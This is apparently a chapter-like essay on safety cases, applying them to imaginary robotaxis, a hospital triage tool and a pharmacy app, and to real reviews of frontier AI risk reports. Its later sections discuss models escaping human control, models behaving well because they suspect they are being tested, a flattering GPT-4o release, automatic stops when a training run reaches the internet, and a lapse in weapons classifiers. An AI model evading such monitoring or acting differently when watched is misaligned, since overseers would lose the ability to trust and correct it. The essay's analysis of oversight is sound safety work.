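Porter and colleagues discuss Munn's objection that ethical principles for AI are meaningless, isolated from engineering practice and toothless. *E-LENS* (Zhou and Chen, 2025) cites findings that 75% of ethical frameworks contain only general principles with very little detail, and that more than 80% offer little or no information on how to apply them.

Porter and colleagues reply that PRAISE defines its terms, covers trade-offs, and draws on detailed work such as checks of training data. They do not claim that principles alone are enough, and concede that PRAISE lacks settled ways to measure many non-physical harms and constraints on autonomy.

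The objection is partly right. The rule that no group may bear only risk was precise enough to stop the imaginary robotaxi service, but "undue" was too vague to settle whether Dora constrained clinicians too much. A team can reduce the problem by turning each vague word into a condition before seeing the results. For example, it could call a constraint undue if a clinician cannot overrule Dora's recommendation without a manager's permission. People could then dispute that definition.

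Other approaches start from something more specific. Zhou and Chen build the case around users' requirements and use a method from safety engineering to find how a system might violate them. This gives developers clearer targets, but in hiring, for example, the user may be a recruiter, while the system's mistakes harm the applicants. *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021), a proposal for the Council of Europe, starts from human rights. Its process includes people who hold those rights and provides for access to a remedy. Rights have an established legal meaning that "equitable" lacks, but the proposal is more than 300 pages long, and a small developer might struggle to follow it even though it scales the work to the risk.

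### When the deliberation ends without agreement

PRAISE's last step appears to assume that people will agree. Porter and colleagues say the deliberation succeeds when nobody has to make an "unpalatable" compromise to endorse the result, but they do not explain what to do if that never happens. They do point out that the top claim concerns reasonable objections, since anyone can reject anything. A taxi firm therefore does not defeat the case merely by refusing every offer.

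Agreement can also mislead, because drivers who cannot afford a long dispute may sign a poor deal. The operator should therefore treat the outcome of the deliberation as evidence for the top claim, and record any remaining objection as a possible defeater, with the name of whoever overruled it.

If the drivers in the imaginary city asked for £30,000 each instead of £15,000, the extra £3 million would add 60p to each trip over five years. With the cost of the ramps, the fare would be £10, still £2 less than passengers pay now. The operator would find it hard to argue that 60p a trip is a heavier burden than the loss of another six months' earnings. If the drivers demanded that no driverless car ever enter the city, the council could weigh their livelihoods against the nine injuries a year that the service is expected to prevent. It might reasonably refuse, as long as the drivers had a chance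 to challenge that estimate.

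## Reviewing a safety case and reopening it after deployment

The operator in the imaginary robotaxi city wrote its own safety case, chose the evidence, and will earn money if the council approves the service. The case may still be right, but the council needs someone else to check it for mistakes before the cars arrive, and again once they are on the road and people start using them in ways nobody tested.

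### How a reviewer attacks a case

The reviewer writes out each step as a claim, its evidence and its warrant, and then lists the defeaters. The operator claimed that its camera software detects wheelchair users as reliably as people on foot, and cited 3,000 test crossings without a miss. A reviewer can look for defeaters in three places:

- The claim may be false. A wheelchair user in another city may already have reported that the same kind of car failed to stop for her.
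- The evidence may be weaker than it looks. The operator may have filmed 100 crossings and replayed each one 30 times with small changes.
- The warrant may fail even if the evidence is sound. All the crossings may have taken place in daylight, although the cars will run all night.

Reviewers can easily miss a failed warrant, because every figure in the case may be correct.

Reviewers also need to know which tests the operator left out. Software that misses 1 in 1,000 wheelchair users has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 crossings without a miss. If the operator ran 14 such sets of crossings, the chance of at least one set without a miss would be about 51%. That set would look the same in the safety case whether it was the only set run or the best of 14. Reviewers should therefore ask for a list of every test, ideally one that the operator filed before running any of them.

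It also matters who gains from approval, and whether they produced the evidence or chose the reviewer. The operator paid for the three-month pilot and picked the dates, and the council may be hoping for licence fees. The reviewer can use these interests to decide where to ask for the raw data, but they don't prove any of the evidence wrong. Wheelchair users and taxi drivers are useful reviewers because they have interests too, and will look hardest for what the operator missed.

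Reviewers should judge a safety case's argument and conclusion separately, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, did this in May. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models carried a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The argument relied partly on a survey about how people inside the company used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. It also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could fully automate that research. METR still accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

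One answer can matter a lot in a small survey. If all 20 people in a random sample say no, up to about 14% of the wider group might still say yes. If one of the 20 had said yes, that limit would be about 22%.

### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn it up, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

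Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the inquiry's explanation that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so writing the safety case became a box-ticking exercise. They treated the aircraft's reliability record as grounds for calling it safe. Thirty years of flying would probably reveal common faults, but it is weak evidence that an ageing aircraft has no rare and fatal one.

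In a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed other faults, including excessive length, obscure language, too little input from operators, and audits that checked only the process. At the hospital, such an audit could confirm that managers had held the right meetings and signed the right forms even if the risk to patients who need an interpreter had tripled.

Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases useful, and thought a careful one would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes the similar view, from Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, that safety cases were meant as "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves".

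### Whether safety cases make systems safer

Leveson (2016), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, argues that engineers whose job is to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is, and that they should instead try to show that it is unsafe. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias.

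Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases". Feakins and colleagues note that authorities including the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. A new name would probably achieve little anyway, since a team can fill in a risk case just as mechanically. Leveson's proposal is more promising because it changes an engineer's job to finding the fire risk, which she can't do just by agreeing that the aircraft has always flown well.

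Defenders of safety cases accept some of this criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call confirmation bias a credible criticism, but say other objections rest on false premises, such as the belief that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. Feakins and colleagues reply similarly to Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence rather than writing safety cases. They see a proper safety case as a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development.

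Leveson seems to suggest that companies prefer safety cases for commercial reasons. Wilkinson replies that complying was neither cheap nor easy, and that it made operators take much more responsibility for managing their own risks. This is a fair reply about motives, but it does not show that accidents became rarer.

Nobody has good evidence on that point, and Habli and colleagues observe that most other safety activities have the same problem. Attempts to quantify confidence in a safety case are no better founded. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found that people who propose such calculations seldom test them by experiment or against history, and usually present one example in which the answer looks plausible. A reviewer should therefore not be reassured when a developer says it is "97% confident" in its top claim.

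Researchers could test part of the method with a simple experiment. They could plant ten flaws in the evidence for a system, give half of a group of reviewers a safety case and the other half only the test reports, and count the flaws each half finds. Until somebody does this, a council should not drop a proven precaution because a safety case is persuasive.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

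Safety cases for AI models have mostly concerned the models' release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, applies them earlier, during training. It proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for doing well. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

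A Chinese financial news site carries a detailed account of the guidelines, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The main rules for review are:

- Another member of staff writes a "dissent report", which looks for holes in the case and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply.
- Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
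- Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time.
- If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI must immediately start a plan to pause all the affected runs.
- Auditors get enough access to check the argument. After a serious incident, OpenAI tells affected third parties as soon as possible and later publishes its findings.

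The dissent report comes close to Leveson's proposal, and approval can lapse under the rule on invalidated cases. But OpenAI was still introducing these rules when it published them, and everyone with a veto works for a company that gains from continuing.

Dissent also depends on how safe people feel. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their firing by OpenAI has made former colleagues afraid to speak. All three worked on safety, and Wang had co-led the company's safety case programme, but this is their side of the dispute. OpenAI and the evaluators Apollo Research also disagree about outside access. OpenAI invited Apollo to spend four months inside the company, and Apollo's head of research now says that OpenAI has limited the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI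 Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026, Anthropic argued in a report that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low. METR reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report was far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

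This is what Clymer and colleagues call an inability argument, and it stops being valid as models improve. About two weeks later, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July. But METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

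Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also cites experience with earlier models as a reason to think that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the new ones. This is reasonable evidence, but it resembles the Nimrod's 30 years of flying, and it becomes weaker as new models differ more from old ones. Anthropic also acknowledges that good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how models will behave in use, because they often suspect that they are being tested.

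The terms of a review affect how much outsiders can learn from it. For the October review, METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it did neither. METR had far more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR was free to disclose the redactions, which is valuable, but readers still have to trust its judgement on evidence they cannot see.

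### The objection that auditors would have to guess

Some people in the AI industry want safety cases to set the pace of AI development. A company would have to convince outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape human control, and would halt development if it failed. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, an essay for the AI Futures Project, argues that this would not work:

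1. Nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe.
2. Auditors will therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgement about complicated and controversial arguments.
3. There will be strong pressure to let AI progress continue.
4. Safety cases will therefore probably fail to stop dangerous models, and companies will carry on with a stamp of approval.

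Westover adds that vague standards invite favouritism, and that blocking deployment does not prevent theft of a company's research. He also compares waiting until a model is nearly too dangerous to deploy to braking only when the car is close to a cliff. As a stopgap, he suggests rules such as barring companies from using any model less than six months old for AI research.

METR's October review supports Westover's first premise, since METR could not reach a confident conclusion about alignment from Anthropic's evidence. The last step of his argument is less certain, because auditors who cannot tell whether a model is safe might refuse to approve it. Westover lists pausing for too long as a lesser worry. An inconclusive audit stops the model if the company has to prove safety, but not if the auditors have to prove danger. The plan puts the burden of proof on the company, and Westover is in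 effect predicting that commercial pressure will shift it to the auditors. His six-month rule also involves judgement, because the choice of six months is arbitrary, but it is much easier to check whether a company has obeyed it.

His argument applies less to the hospital's tool or the robotaxis. People can count these systems' failures, each failure harms a limited number of people, and the hospital or the council can stop using the systems.

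Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, agrees that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. She wants outside investigators to produce more evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that readers can form their own views. People outside the companies could be harmed by a catastrophe but have less to gain from faster AI development, so they would probably balance safety and speed differently. Publication also lets other scientists judge the investigators' work, and makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring friendly investigators.

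### Explaining a case to the people it affects

Published evidence is of little use to people who cannot follow it. Anthropic's August report is 186 pages long, according to the blog post about it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), and a patient in an emergency department needs something much shorter.

The philosopher Paul Grice described four maxims that people follow when they are trying to have a useful conversation. They also work as a check on how well someone explains a safety case:

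- Quantity: say as much as the listener needs, and no more.
- Quality: say only what you believe and have evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

A patient might ask a nurse, through an interpreter, whether the computer will make her wait longer. If the nurse replies that the software scored 0.94 for accuracy, the answer may be true but is irrelevant to her. If the nurse says that every system has risks and that this one only assists the staff, the answer is clear and brief but leaves out what she most needs to know. A better answer would be, "It rarely makes serious mistakes, but it makes them twice as often for patients who need an interpreter, about 1 in 10,000. If you feel worse, press this button and a nurse will check you." A software engineer asking the same question might also want the test results.

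The maxims help a speaker to get across a claim that is already justified, but affected people may want to dispute whether it is. For that, the patient or her family would need:

- the version of the software that ranked her, and the reasons for her place in the queue
- the number of mistakes among patients like her, as well as the average
- the acceptance criterion, and the name of whoever set it
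- the objections that other people have raised, with the hospital's replies
- someone with the power to change the decision, and a deadline for an answer
- an interpreter, and an adviser who can read the full case for her

Developers will want to keep some evidence confidential. An expert chosen by the affected people could read this evidence in private and then state publicly whether it changes the conclusion. METR's right to disclose redactions is a step in this direction.

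### New technology as a social experiment

No review before launch can find every fault. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel argues that when people cannot know a technology's risks until it is in use, introducing it amounts to a social experiment on those it affects. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), he adapts conditions for such experiments from the ethics of medical research. An experiment should go ahead only if there is no other reasonable way to learn about the risks. Those in charge should contain the risks, monitor the results, expand gradually, and be able and willing to stop. The people affected should know about the experiment, have a say in how it is run and when it ends, and be able to withdraw. Vulnerable people need extra protection, and any harm should be reversible or, failing that, compensated.

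Calling a deployment an "experiment" could become an excuse for releasing half-tested software, but the condition about other ways of learning guards against this. If the hospital can find a fault by replaying last year's cases, it must not leave the fault to be discovered when it delays a patient's care. A patient on a stretcher also cannot withdraw from the experiment, so the hospital has to do more to meet the other conditions.

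Expanding access in stages limits harm while evidence accumulates. The pharmacy could size each stage so that even the highest error rate consistent with its evidence would do limited damage. It might begin with the 300 pharmacists, who would check every answer. If none of the first 30,000 answers were dangerous, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the rate of dangerous answers. The pharmacy could then open the app to 20,000 customers, who would ask about 10,000 questions a day and get at most about one dangerous answer a day.

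Customers ask different questions from pharmacists, so the first limit may not hold for them. Staff would therefore review 1,000 randomly chosen answers to customers every day. If they found nothing dangerous in 90 days, the limit for customers would be 1 in 30,000, and the pharmacy could expand to 60,000 people and expect at most about one dangerous answer a day. If it expanded straight to two million customers with the same limit, it could expect up to about 33 a day.

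The first customers face the most uncertainty. The pharmacy should tell them so, and should not pick a district because its residents rarely complain.

Stopping also has to remain possible in practice. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o within days because it still had the previous one. If the hospital's nurses have not ranked patients themselves for three years, they may no longer be able to do it well enough to take over from the tool. The hospital could keep their skills up by having them work without the tool for one shift a month.

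### Triggers fixed in advance

After the robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, Cruise's chief executive kept the fleet on the road because he considered the event extremely rare. People who have invested years in a system can nearly always find a reason to continue, so they should decide before launch what would make them stop. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* gives examples of stopping models in training. Training runs have no live internet access, and if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the run stops automatically. When someone orders a halt, a central system can stop the model's output within 35 seconds.

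The hospital needs triggers based on harm to patients as well. It plans to use each version of the tool where it works better, and expects 2 wrongful delays a year among the 20,000 patients who need an interpreter and 9 among the other 180,000. If nurses working alone would wrongly delay 4 patients in 10,000, a sample set of triggers might be:

| What the hospital watches | Trigger | What happens |
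|---|---|---|
| Wrongful delays, patients who need an interpreter | 5 in a calendar year | A second nurse checks every ranking for these patients |
| Wrongful delays, patients who need an interpreter | 9 in a calendar year | Nurses rank these patients without the tool |
| Wrongful delays, other patients | 15 in a calendar year | An independent doctor looks for the cause within a week |
| Rankings that should be impossible, such as an unconscious patient in the lowest category | 1 | The tool stops until the supplier has explained and fixed the fault |
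| Messages about changes in the queue | Fewer than 27 of 30 correct in any language | Staff tell these patients in person, with an interpreter |
| Complaints | 3 in a month about the same problem | A panel of patients and an independent doctor reply within 10 working days |
| Missing records | Interpreter use left blank for more than 2% of patients in a month | Staff fill the gaps, and the panel treats the figures as unreliable until they have |

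A withdrawal trigger must account for what would replace the system. Nurses working alone would wrongly delay about 8 patients a year who need an interpreter. Withdrawing the tool after five delays might put these patients in more danger, so the hospital adds a check at that point instead.

Any trigger is imperfect when delays are this rare. If the true rate is still 2 delays a year, the hospital has about a 5% chance of reaching the trigger of five and raising a false alarm. If the rate has tripled to 6, it has a 71% chance of reaching five within the year and a 29% chance of missing the change. Lowering the trigger to four would raise the chance of detecting the increase to 85%, but also raise the chance of a false alarm to 14%. A false alarm takes up some nursing time, but a missed increase harms patients' health, so patients should help choose the trigger.

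Any nurse in charge of a shift should be able to stop the tool, but only the panel should be able to restart it. Managers should publish every trigger that goes off and every change to the list. Otherwise they could quietly raise the limit from five delays to eight in the year when the fifth occurs.

### Complaints and model changes

Complaints can reveal harms that the hospital never thought to measure. They also understate the harm, because many people never complain. The hospital should therefore take complaints by phone and in person, in every language its patients speak, and accept them from relatives and nurses.

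A patient who complains also needs redress, beginning with an immediate medical check if she is still waiting. Afterwards she should get an explanation, compensation for any harm, and a way to appeal to someone independent of the hospital and the supplier. The hospital should set the terms of compensation before launch, because once someone has been hurt it will have a financial reason to dispute each claim.

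A software update reopens the safety case even if nobody has complained. The reviewer can mark every piece of evidence that came from the old version. Some of it will still apply, such as the survey of what patients consider fair. Test results and reliability records need a new justification for applying them to the updated version, and someone has to rerun the tests that patients helped to write.

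To check an update, the hospital could run 3,000 past cases that involved an interpreter through both versions and have doctors read only the cases where the rankings differ, without telling them which version produced which ranking. If the versions disagreed on 60 cases and the doctors preferred the old ranking in 40, the update would probably be worse for these patients, because a split that uneven would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. The old version should stay in use until the new one has passed.

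Safeguards can also fail without an update. According to the same blog post, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had found an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen for help with chemical and biological weapons. It revised its earlier risk rating for known weapons of this kind. Anyone who relied on the earlier rating during those months was relying on a safeguard that was partly missing. A developer can catch such gaps sooner by sending its own system a few forbidden requests every day and reviewing the safety case if even one gets through.
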